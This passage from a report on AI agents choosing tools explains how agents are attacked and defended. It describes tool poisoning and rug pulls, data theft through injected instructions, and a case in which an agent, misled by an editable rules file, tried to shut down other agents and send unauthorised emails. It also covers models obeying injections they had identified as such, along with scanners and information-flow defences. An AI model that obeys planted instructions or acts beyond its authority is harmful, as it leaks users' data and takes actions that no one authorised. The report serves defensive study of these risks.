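Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool in these runs. But Li and colleagues found that the same model always picked the first of two order-placing tools when they differed only in name or description. The preferred position can therefore change with the test, so a service cannot count on any one position being best.

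Position matters most when the model has little else to distinguish the tools. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models tended either to favour one service strongly or to follow the order of the list. The effect of wording also depends on position. For nano, Wang estimated that praise multiplied a tool's odds by about 5 in first place and about 130 in second, whereas the simple formula gives the same factor for both. Since the host assembles the list, it can give a service an advantage by reordering the tools, without changing any description.

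The effect of a brand is harder to separate from the effect of wording. With GPT-4.1, a tool with "Developed by Google" added to its description had a correct-use rate of 67%, compared with 47% for the original. The same phrase had little effect on Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. But any developer can add that phrase, so the result shows the effect of a claim. A true brand bias would come from what the model learned about a company in training.

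There is strong evidence that brand names bias models' choices of products. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a model chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. Nine of the brands were invented, and the model recommended the real one in all 670 trials. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that 12 models strongly preferred particular sources when choosing news stories, research papers and sellers, even after controlling for content.

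There is less evidence that exposure in training affects which tools a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-detection tool. The tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would get from an even split among five tools. Exposure in training can therefore make a model pick a tool more often. A new service can quickly copy a rival's description, but it can't copy the years of web mentions that a model may have seen in training.

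### The incentive to add praise

Wang describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by taking a step that leaves both worse off. The formula can show this with invented prices. Suppose there are 1,000 hotel searches, each worth €1 to the service that receives it, and that wording which adds 1 to a service's score costs €100 to write and test. The table gives the earnings of Tejo Stays first and Alfama Rooms second:

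| | Alfama Rooms stays plain | Alfama Rooms adds praise |
|---|---|---|
| **Tejo Stays stays plain** | €500, €500 | €269, €631 |
| **Tejo Stays adds praise** | €631, €269 | €400, €400 |

Tejo Stays and Alfama Rooms each earn more by adding praise, whatever the other does, so both add it and earn €400 instead of the €500 they would earn if neither did. Using the effects measured in the experiment, Wang calculated that praise would be profitable in a two-tool market unless it cost more than 92% of the value of half the traffic with nano, or 82% with mini, and a few flattering sentences cost far less than that to write.

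Most of the advantage disappears when both descriptions use strong wording. Faghih and colleagues tested their short edit against the longer one, and the two averaged 37% and 38% correct use across ten models, although individual models still had clear preferences.

Extra text in tool descriptions burdens the host and the user. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool, before the agent had read the user's request. Each promotional claim adds to that total and leaves less room for the task.

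### Remedies and their costs

**Neutral rewriting.** A host or tool directory can remove the sales language and show each tool's functions and limits as separate fields. When Wang did this for tasks with a numeric limit, nano picked the capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%, and mini in 100%, up from 89%. Most of nano's gain came from weakening the praise, since it picked the capable tool in 84% of trials when the descriptions were plain prose without praise. Somebody still has to check the fields, because the limits listed there can be false.

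TRUSTDESC, a system built by Ye and colleagues, generates tool descriptions from code instead of relying on the service's claims. It extracts the code behind a tool, has a language model describe what the code does, and runs the tool to test the description. On 52 tools, each description took about 26 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents, and agents completed 4.3% more tasks. However, the system needs the source code, which a commercial hotel service would rarely share. A dishonest developer can also put misleading names in the code, which succeeded in 45% to 67% of attempts over repeated rounds of testing.

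Whoever rewrites tool descriptions has power over how every competitor appears. A careless rewrite might delete a useful detail, such as free cancellation, along with praise like "world-class". A host can instead forbid some wording, as OpenAI does with its fair-play rule for ChatGPT apps, or label paid entries. In Wang's exploratory runs, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the tool with the sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners had a detectable effect only on Claude. Labels also depend on someone disclosing who has paid.

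Listing services in random order takes almost no work and gives each one an equal share of the good positions over many requests. However, wording and brand still influence the agent's choice, and the same request may go to different services on different days.

Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model lists the tools that can do the job, and a program picks one at random. To measure bias, they calculated the share of choices that would have to change for each service to be picked equally often, did the same for list positions, and averaged the two. With GPT-4.1 mini, this average fell from 38% to 9%. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and using it adds a model call to each request. Random choice is fair to the user only if the tools are equally good. If Alfama Rooms is 10% cheaper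 for the same rooms, random choice still sends half the travellers to the more expensive service.

**Usage records.** Faghih and colleagues propose giving models records of how tools have performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. The model would then have evidence from a source other than the service. Not all reliability scores are based on usage, however. *RATED* (2026) bases its scores on how well a tool's name matches its description, the credibility of its source and the quality of its documentation. A service could improve the first and third by editing its text.

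Agents may also be unreliable at reporting whether a tool worked. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with deliberately corrupted tool results, and the models adopted the false answer from web search 68% of the time on average. Labels showing a tool's reliability helped only partly. An agent that accepts a wrong answer would presumably record the call as successful. A system that collects these records would also need protection against faked calls, its operator would learn a good deal about what users do, and new services would start with no history.

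The host can ask the user which service to call, but this takes the user's time and attention. Users typically don't see the full descriptions when an agent makes a call, as Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Showing them the text may not be enough. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) found that models often choose tools with optimised deceptive descriptions, and that people could not tell these descriptions from honest ones.

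A saved preference takes less effort from the user. Someone who trusts Tejo Stays could choose it once for all hotel searches, and the host could then load only that service's search tool. The model couldn't override the preference by calling another service's tool, as it might with Exa and Context7. But if Alfama Rooms had a cheaper room, the user wouldn't see it.

For a read-only search, the agent can also call both services and compare the results. This requires a second call and uses more of the context window, and the agent's recommendation then depends on which facts each service includes in its answer.

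## Instructions hidden in service text, and the defences

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a tool description that instructs the model to open a private file or send its contents to a stranger. Attackers can also put such instructions in the results that a service returns. Praise in a tool description, by contrast, is only meant to influence which service the agent chooses.

### Why a model can take a service's text for an order

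An ordinary booking site can store a guest's comment without running it as a command, because the program handles commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. For this reason, *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, describes prompt injection as a structural feature that no bug fix will remove.

A model can't ignore every instruction from a service. Tejo Stays may tell the agent to send dates in a certain format or to check availability before it quotes a price. An agent that ignored these instructions would use the tools badly, so training has to teach the model to follow some of a service's instructions and refuse others that look much the same.

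A poisoned tool description can affect an agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The host normally loads the descriptions before the model chooses a tool, and the model receives them again on every pass. Suppose the Lisbon traveller connected a weather service some weeks ago, and its description contains an instruction about outgoing email. When the traveller asks the agent to email a friend, the model has that instruction in its context. Requiring permission to run the weather tool doesn't help, because the agent runs only the email tool. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, cite an automated method for writing poisoned descriptions that had a success rate of 84%.

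### Where the orders enter

Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish three entry points for hidden instructions by the stage at which they take effect. Tool descriptions influence the model while it plans, so an instruction there can affect any request. Parameter descriptions matter when the model fills in a call. An attacker can use one to elicit more data than the tool needs, so that private data reaches the service as an argument in what looks like a normal request. Tool results take effect after the call, when the model decides what to do next.

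A host can inspect a service's descriptions before the user asks for anything, but it can inspect a result only after the agent has made the call. Results also have far more authors. The developer of the Tejo Stays server writes its descriptions, but its results may include reviews by thousands of guests. The host has to inspect descriptions more than once, because a service can change them after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

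### Malicious services and honest ones

A hostile instruction in a service's result may come from the service itself or from a stranger whose text an honest service passes along. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) treats these as separate kinds of attacker because they have different powers. Someone who publishes a malicious server controls its descriptions and results, and may also be able to run code on the user's computer. Someone who posts a hostile review or sends a hostile email can only write text and hope that an agent reads it.

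Errico and colleagues list a case in which an unofficial server for Postmark, an email delivery company, silently sent attackers a blind copy of every email. The server's code did this, so the model didn't have to follow any hidden instruction. They also explain why users struggle to avoid such servers. In 2025, Slack had no official MCP server, but two unofficial packages had names that looked official. The MCP registry required only proof that a developer owned the relevant GitHub repository or web domain, and did not review the code.

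Microsoft's Copilot shows that prompt injection is a risk even when the provider is honest. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) cites attacks from June 2026 that leaked private calendar and mailbox data from Copilot to malicious servers. The title of its source suggests that security researchers built the attacks, so they may have had no victims. Errico and colleagues list a 2025 flaw in Copilot that also let hidden prompts extract sensitive data.

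An honest service can also deliver text that an attacker later changes. *Caging the Agents* recounts a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules and keep a link to them. GitHub only stored the rules, in a file that the outsider could still edit. After later edits, the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

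Vetting services before connecting them helps against malicious servers. It helps much less against text written by strangers, which can reach the agent through a reputable mailbox or travel site that even a careful user would connect.

### Attack rates in 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested tool poisoning with tools that actually ran. In each trial, they connected an agent to an honest server with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned text. They planted a secret in a shared folder and ran a web server to stand in for the attacker's. The user's request was always harmless. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker or if a request reached the attacker's server.

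They tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 setups: 11 toolkits for building agents and a direct connection to the model. That made 9,720 trials, run from July 22 to 24, 2026, of which 9,215 produced a verdict. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of those 9,215, or 22.9%. In 742 trials a request reached the attacker's web server, and in 255 of those it contained the planted secret.

These last figures understate the danger of a malicious service. In 1,067 other trials, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools with the attacker's address, and the test version of the tool only recorded the call. A real attacker would already have received whatever the call contained.

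The choice of model made the largest difference, as these selected results show:

| Model | Successful attacks | Trials with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
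| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5's rate leaves out trials in which a content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. If all of those were counted as successful attacks, the least favourable reading, the rate would rise to 13.5%. Newer Claude models resisted attacks much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a newer model isn't always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed 21.6% of the time, about twice as often as its predecessor, Mistral Large 2.

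In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the order. Attacks that used Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time, while text hidden in invisible characters never worked.

None of the toolkits checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. In nine of the 12 setups, including the direct connection at 25.3%, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. Two toolkits did better by accident. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 attacks that copied the name of a legitimate tool. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing call.

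Huang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the choice of client application matters more than the choice of model. They tested seven finished applications, nearly all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five did not check tool descriptions in advance. Finished applications have warnings and approval dialogs, which Shaikh and Montaruli's bare toolkits lacked. Huang's results therefore show that the application can make a difference with the same model. But the study barely varied the model, so it can't show that the model matters less.

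Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problems to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls. LangChain, whose toolkit is the most downloaded, answered that its library should pass on information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack toolkit, expects users to vet servers themselves. Each answer is defensible for a single component, but together they leave the user relying on the model's training.

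### Repeated and new attacks

A single success rate doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

VentureBeat reported how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, which made repetition less effective. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the rate depends on what the agent is doing as well as on its model.

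Fixed tests can also make models look safer than they are, because attackers invent new attacks. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find them. In tests of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, where the instructions came from outside content rather than the user, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, and they acknowledge that a model may have resisted some of them because its training included similar ones.

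Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for the next versions, resistance to indirect injection improved again. The commentary also says that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify, a relative weakness that an attacker could use.

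### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can use malicious instructions to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content such as reviews, and can communicate externally. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that reads no untrusted content never receives the instructions, and one that can't communicate externally can't send the data out.

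Users often assemble the combination without noticing, because they connect services one at a time and each connection looks reasonable. Errico and colleagues describe an attack in which the agent reads a hostile instruction in one system, collects data from another and sends it out through a third. The attacker may have no access to the system that holds the data, but the agent does. A mailbox can provide the whole combination by itself, since it contains private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send mail.

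Outside communication includes tool calls as well as email. Every tool call sends its arguments to a service, so a malicious service provides both the hostile text and a route for sending data out. If the user then connects a calendar or a folder of documents, the agent also has access to private data, which completes the combination.

A host can prevent this kind of theft by removing one element of the trifecta. For example, it could read hotel reviews in a separate session that has no access to the mailbox, but the agent then couldn't check the traveller's emails while comparing hotels. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving agents only the tools a task requires and keeping human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations. Approval is still needed when the trifecta is incomplete, because an instruction to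 delete files causes damage without sending any data out.

### Models that rank their sources

AI companies train their models to give instructions different weight depending on their source. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the levels from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. The model should follow a lower-level instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-level one, and should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output.

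Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, distinguishes more sharply between instructions and information. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the companies that build products with it and from users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on guidance from those three sources. This rule applies even when the instructions in the email don't conflict with the user's, which matters because users rarely forbid actions they haven't imagined.

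To teach the ranking, OpenAI built training conversations in which one message sets a simple restriction and a lower-ranking message is written to make the model break it. A short program checks the answer, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgment. After OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way, its score on one test of conflicts between developers and users rose from 76% to 91%. It also did better on two prompt injection tests, with a substantial gain on the one OpenAI built.

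The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 46% to 40%. It did not refuse many more harmless requests, and its scores on science and mathematics tests stayed about the same.

Ranking protects less well against poisoned descriptions than against hostile results. Song and colleagues point out that hosts typically load tool descriptions into the privileged part of the context, alongside the host company's own rules. A description from Tejo Stays may therefore carry more authority than the user's request, while a review from the same service carries the least. The host could correct this by marking descriptions as untrusted, but the model would still have to follow the useful parts.

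### Checks on tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions for commands combined with tool names or web addresses, for encoded text and for unusual length. It needs no language model and takes almost no time. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. Six of those nine contained useful advice to use another tool from the same server. The scanner missed attacks that were worded like company policy, used another language or arrived outside the description. They also recommend storing a fingerprint of each description and warning the user if it changes, which would catch a rug pull but not a description that was malicious from the start.

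**Rewriting from code.** TRUSTDESC, the system by Ye and colleagues, discards the developer's text and generates a tool's description from its code. It starts from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows the code from there, dropping any parts that can't run. It then removes the developer's comments, shortens long names and has a language model describe what remains. An agent tests the claims in the draft, and TRUSTDESC deletes those that fail. For example, one draft stated that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error when the agent tried this, so TRUSTDESC deleted the claim.

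The method removed all the harmful wording from the seven publicly known poisoned or misleading descriptions that Ye and colleagues collected. That is a small sample, but the rise in completed tasks shows that the method also helps with honest tools, and the average running cost rose by only 0.3%. Misleading names in the code were a weaker attack than their success rate of 45% to 67% suggests, because that figure is the altered tool's share of selections against an otherwise equal rival, so 50% would mean no effect. Fifteen rounds of refinement produced no upward trend.

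Song and colleagues keep the developer's description and check it against the tool's code. A language model summarises the code, then compares the summary with the description in a separate prompt. They tested this on 377 poisoned tools and 126 clean ones. The best model missed 16 poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 15 clean ones, an accuracy of 93.8%. Flagging every tool would have scored 75%. In two of the misses, the poisoned text disrupted the checking model, which returned no usable answer.

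Poisoned tools are much rarer outside such a test, so false alarms would make up more of the warnings. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. If the same share of 1,000 tools were poisoned, the checker would catch about 53 of the 55 but would also flag about 113 unpoisoned tools, so about a third of its warnings would be correct. The share of correct warnings could be higher in practice, because 14 of the 15 false alarms came from test tools whose code was simpler than their descriptions indicated.

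Both code-based methods need the source code. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 servers and had to drop eight because they were remote or required paid accounts. Both methods also assume that the code itself is not malicious, and neither examines tool results, so they would miss malicious instructions in a hotel review.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking limits what a hostile instruction can achieve even if it fools the model. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with its origin and checks those labels before the agent acts. The agent can still include data from an untrusted source in an answer, but the software does not let that data determine consequential choices, such as who receives an email.

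Suppose the traveller asks the agent to pick the quietest hotel in Lisbon from the reviews and email the details to a friend, Marta. A planning model sees only this request and writes the whole plan before any tool runs:

```text
hotels  = search_hotels("Lisbon", "2027-05-14", 2, 150)
reviews = get_reviews(hotels)
choice  = pick_quietest(hotels, reviews)
address = look_up_contact("Marta")
send_email(to = address, body = choice)
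```

The `pick_quietest` step uses a second model, which reads the reviews but can't call any tools. Each value gets an integrity label of 1 if it comes from a trusted source and 0 if it does not. When a step combines several inputs, the output takes the lowest label among them:

*I*(output) = min(*I*(input₁), …, *I*(inputₙ))

| Value | Where it comes from | Integrity | Can it set the recipient? |
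|---|---|---|---|
| `reviews` | Guests of the hotels | 0 | No |
| `choice` | Hotel data and reviews | 0 | No, but it can go in the body |
| `address` | The user's request and contact list | 1 | Yes |

Suppose one review orders the agent to send the email to a stranger. The second model may obey and put the stranger's address in `choice`, but the plan puts that value in the body of the email and takes the recipient from the contact list. If a faulty plan used `choice` as the recipient, the software would detect the label 0 and block the email. The protection holds even if the model obeys every hostile order, provided that strangers can't edit the contact list.

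Confidentiality labels, the second kind, specify who may receive the data. If the email also included dates from the traveller's private calendar, the software could check whether Marta was allowed to have them and, if not, stop the agent from sending them. This check is separate from the one based on integrity labels, which prevents text in a review from determining the recipient.

The rules also block some legitimate requests. If the traveller asks the agent to email the chosen hotel about street noise, the address has to come from Tejo Stays, so its label is 0 and the software stops the message. The host can then ask the traveller to approve the address, but the dialog has to show it clearly. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, a programming agent, displayed all of a call's arguments but made users scroll sideways to see long values, so an attacker could hide stolen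 data off the screen.

Conditions cause a subtler problem. If the traveller asks the agent to email Marta only if the reviews mention a quiet street, the reviews determine whether she gets an email, even though they don't set the recipient. Computer scientists call this a control dependency. A strict rule would block the request, while a looser one would let a reviewer decide whether the agent sends the email. An agent with a fixed plan also can't add a step when a review mentions building work next door.

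*SPA* (2026) applies this method to agents that keep data from one request to the next. It requires a complete plan before any tool runs, so the software can check the data each step uses and the conditions that control the step. The labels stay with saved data, so a review the traveller saves on Monday is still labelled untrusted when the agent uses it on Tuesday. *SPA* also keeps the saved text away from the planning model. Its tests on simulated tasks confirmed that strong enforcement makes the agent less useful.

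### Text that gives no orders

Suppose the review instead gives the agent no instructions but falsely states that Casa Graça has building work outside every morning until June. A model that treats reviews as information will take the claim into account, as the traveller asked. The scanner and the code-based checks examine tool descriptions, so they never process the review. Information-flow tracking stops the review from changing the email's recipient, but it has to let reviews affect the choice of hotel, so Marta receives an email recommending Hotel Rossio Sul.

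*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* gives a general reason why separating instructions from data can't solve prompt injection. An attacker can misrepresent where information comes from or which rules apply to make an improper flow of information look legitimate. The paper argues that an attacker can always do this unless the defender tightens the rules so far that they also block legitimate flows. In the Lisbon example, a host could stop false reviews from influencing the choice by ignoring all reviews, but then the agent couldn't find out which hotel is quiet.

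## What a service can achieve by choosing which facts to report

A service can steer an agent by choosing which facts to report, without a false review or a hidden instruction. Suppose Tejo Stays has 40 Lisbon hotels under €150 and sends the agent only two, with Casa Graça first. Every statement in the result is true, but it leaves out Casa Graça's cancellation fee. A filter for hostile instructions would not flag this result.

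The agent could allow for this, since it can infer that Tejo Stays earns money from bookings. Economists have found that when a fully rational buyer understands the seller's motives, the seller either talks the buyer into many bad purchases or ends up disclosing everything, depending on the assumptions.

### Recommendations under a known rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers can also be used for hotels. Of every 100 hotels that Tejo Stays might propose, 30 suit the user and 70 don't. The agent books a hotel if the chance that it suits the user is at least 50%, so without more information it never books. Tejo Stays earns a commission on every booking, suitable or not.

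If Tejo Stays always told the agent which hotels were suitable, it would get 30 bookings. It can double that by committing to a rule that the agent knows. It recommends all 30 suitable hotels and also 3/7 of the unsuitable ones, which is another 30. The chance that a recommended hotel suits the user is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough for the agent to book. It books 60 times out of 100, although it knows that only 30 of the hotels are suitable and that Tejo Stays chose the rule to get bookings. Tejo Stays can't go above 3/7, because the chance would fall below 0.5 and the agent would stop booking altogether.

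To see what this does to the user, count a suitable booking as +1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no booking as 0:

| What the agent receives | Bookings per 100 requests | Suitable bookings | User's average gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full information | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Recommendations under the service's best rule | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| The same recommendations, each with an independent check | 30 | 30 | 0.3, less the cost of checking |

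With the service's best rule, the user does no better on average than with no information. An independent check after each recommendation, for instance on the hotel's own website, is worth up to 0.5, because the agent can then book only the suitable half of the recommendations instead of taking an even gamble worth 0. Since Tejo Stays makes 60 recommendations per 100 requests, checking all of them restores the full 0.3 per request.

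The host can also improve the user's position by being harder to satisfy. Suppose it books only when the chance of a suitable hotel is at least *t*, and Tejo Stays adapts its rule to that threshold. The agent then books in a share 0.3/*t* of requests, and the user's average gain is

(0.3/*t*) × (*t* − (1 − *t*)) = 0.3 × (2 − 1/*t*)

The user's gain is 0 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.2 at 0.75 and the full 0.3 at 1. The host must keep to the threshold even when a hotel with a 60% chance looks worth booking, which is easier for a fixed program than for a tired traveller. If Tejo Stays doesn't adapt, the agent makes no bookings and the user gains 0, as before.

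Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a finding once it is known. Without that commitment, Tejo Stays would want to recommend the remaining 40 hotels too. A rational agent would expect this and ignore the recommendations. A credulous agent would book all 100 hotels, and its user would lose an average of 0.4 per request.

Software can make such a commitment believable. A service might publish the criteria for a "quiet hotel" badge and apply them automatically. A host that sees the outcomes of thousands of bookings could also estimate how often a service's recommendations turn out well, even if the service never publishes its criteria.

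### When silence counts as bad news

Two papers from 1981, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, independently reached the opposite result. In Milgrom's version, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The buyer assumes any missing fact is as bad as possible, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

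Suppose hotels charge cancellation fees of €0, €50, €100 or €150, and each fee is equally common. If no hotel disclosed its fee, the agent would assume the average, €75, so hotels that charge €0 or €50 would gain by disclosing. The agent would then expect an average of €125 from the silent hotels, so those that charge €100 would disclose as well. Only the €150 hotels would stay silent, and the agent could infer their fee from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

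Unravelling stops early if the agent can't tell whether a service is hiding a fact or doesn't have it. Suppose Tejo Stays lacks the fee for half its hotels, regardless of what they charge. Of the fees it has, it can report those of €0 and €50 and withhold the higher ones. A rational agent would estimate a missing fee at about €92, since Tejo Stays doesn't have many of the missing fees. Hotels that charge €100 or €150 therefore look cheaper than they are, while a hotel that charges no fee looks more expensive than it is if that information is missing.

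A host can create the same confusion by dropping part of a result, as the clients that forward only plain text do. If Tejo Stays discloses a fee and the host removes that disclosure, an agent that assumes a missing fact is unfavourable will penalise Tejo Stays for an omission it didn't make. The agent's assumption is also unreliable when reporting is burdensome, because a service may then leave out a favourable fact.

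A model's limited context causes a different problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of a larger number of facts, and showed that the salesman can then report the *k* most favourable. The buyer knows this and discounts what he reports, but still doesn't learn the other facts.

Suppose there are ten facts about each hotel, but a summary can include only three. Each fact has a 70% chance of being favourable at a good hotel and a 30% chance at a poor one. If the service picks the facts, it can find three favourable ones for 99.8% of good hotels and 62% of poor ones. If the agent picks three facts without knowing what they say, all three are favourable for 34.3% of good hotels and 2.7% of poor ones. If a hotel is initially equally likely to be good or poor, seeing three favourable facts raises the chance that it is good to 62% when the service picked them and 93% when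 the agent did. An agent can learn much more by asking three questions of its own than by reading three facts chosen by the service, provided that the service answers truthfully.

### Required fields

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model fits recommendations, badges and rankings, where a service uses a stable rule to condense many facts into one signal. Milgrom's model fits individual facts that the agent expects every hotel to have and that someone can verify, such as the price or the cancellation fee. If a service doesn't commit to a rule and nobody can check its claims, neither model applies, and the agent has little reason to trust what it reads.

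A protocol can make Milgrom's model apply to more facts by requiring a field for each one. MCP lets each service design its own result format, so Tejo Stays can define one without a field for a cancellation fee. A shared format for hotels could instead require `cancellationFee` in every entry and accept either an amount or "unknown". Software could then reject any entry without the field, so the agent would no longer have to notice the omission itself.

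Some services would answer "unknown" to hide unfavorable facts, but the host can count how often each service gives that answer. If Tejo Stays lists the fee as unknown for half its hotels and Alfama Rooms does so for 2%, the host has a reason to doubt Tejo Stays or to ask the hotels directly. The host can also compare reported fees with the terms on the final booking page, which would expose false amounts.

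Required fields cover only the facts that the format's designers thought of, and a quality like "quiet" is much harder to define than a fee. Each field also takes up space in the context, and the fields don't help if the host drops structured data. But for common and costly surprises such as fees, requiring a field takes less effort than relying on every model to notice what a paragraph leaves out.

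### Position in a list

Both economic models assume that the buyer draws the right conclusions from the available facts. Language models sometimes fail to do this even with complete information, which gives a service more ways to influence them.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to estimate how each affected the models' choices.

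All three models picked products in the top row more often, but they differed on columns. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 picked more often from the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third and fourth. Position still affected the models' choices when they received a ranked list of data with no images, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from picking more often from the bottom row to picking more often from the top.

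The models also favored products the shop endorsed. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a typical product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badge at random, so it contained no information about quality. A real shop's badge might, but the models could not find out how the shop assigned it. They behaved much like the credulous agent in the hotel example.

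The models sometimes failed to choose the better listing when its advantage was small. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one in about 9% of trials. When one listing had a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 did not choose it in 28.7% of trials.

Newer results suggest that position has less influence on stronger models when the options differ in ways that matter. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 booking tasks with data from 179 real New York hotels, and repeated each task with the hotels reordered. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' attributes to varying degrees, although some still leaned towards one position.

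Two other studies also found that position had little effect on some models. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports two tests in which changes in position changed Gemini-3-pro's accuracy by at most two percentage points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and most of the models showed little position bias, less than the people did.

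These findings are compatible with GPT-5.4-mini's strong preference for the first of two equivalent tools, because the model had little else to base its choice on. A service that controls the order of its results can therefore determine which of two similar hotels an agent chooses, but it will find it harder to get a strong model to choose a clearly worse one.

A service can still exploit a model's preferences by choosing which hotels to include. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev estimated that, at a reference price of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for an extra point of review score and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500 more. A service that guessed which model it was dealing with could leave out cheaper hotels when the model gives price less weight. The user would see a well-reviewed hotel within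 budget and have no reason to complain.

### The first offer

Position in a list matters less than the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for orders. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. An order counted as satisfactory only if it met every requirement, and the agent was supposed to find the cheapest one that did.

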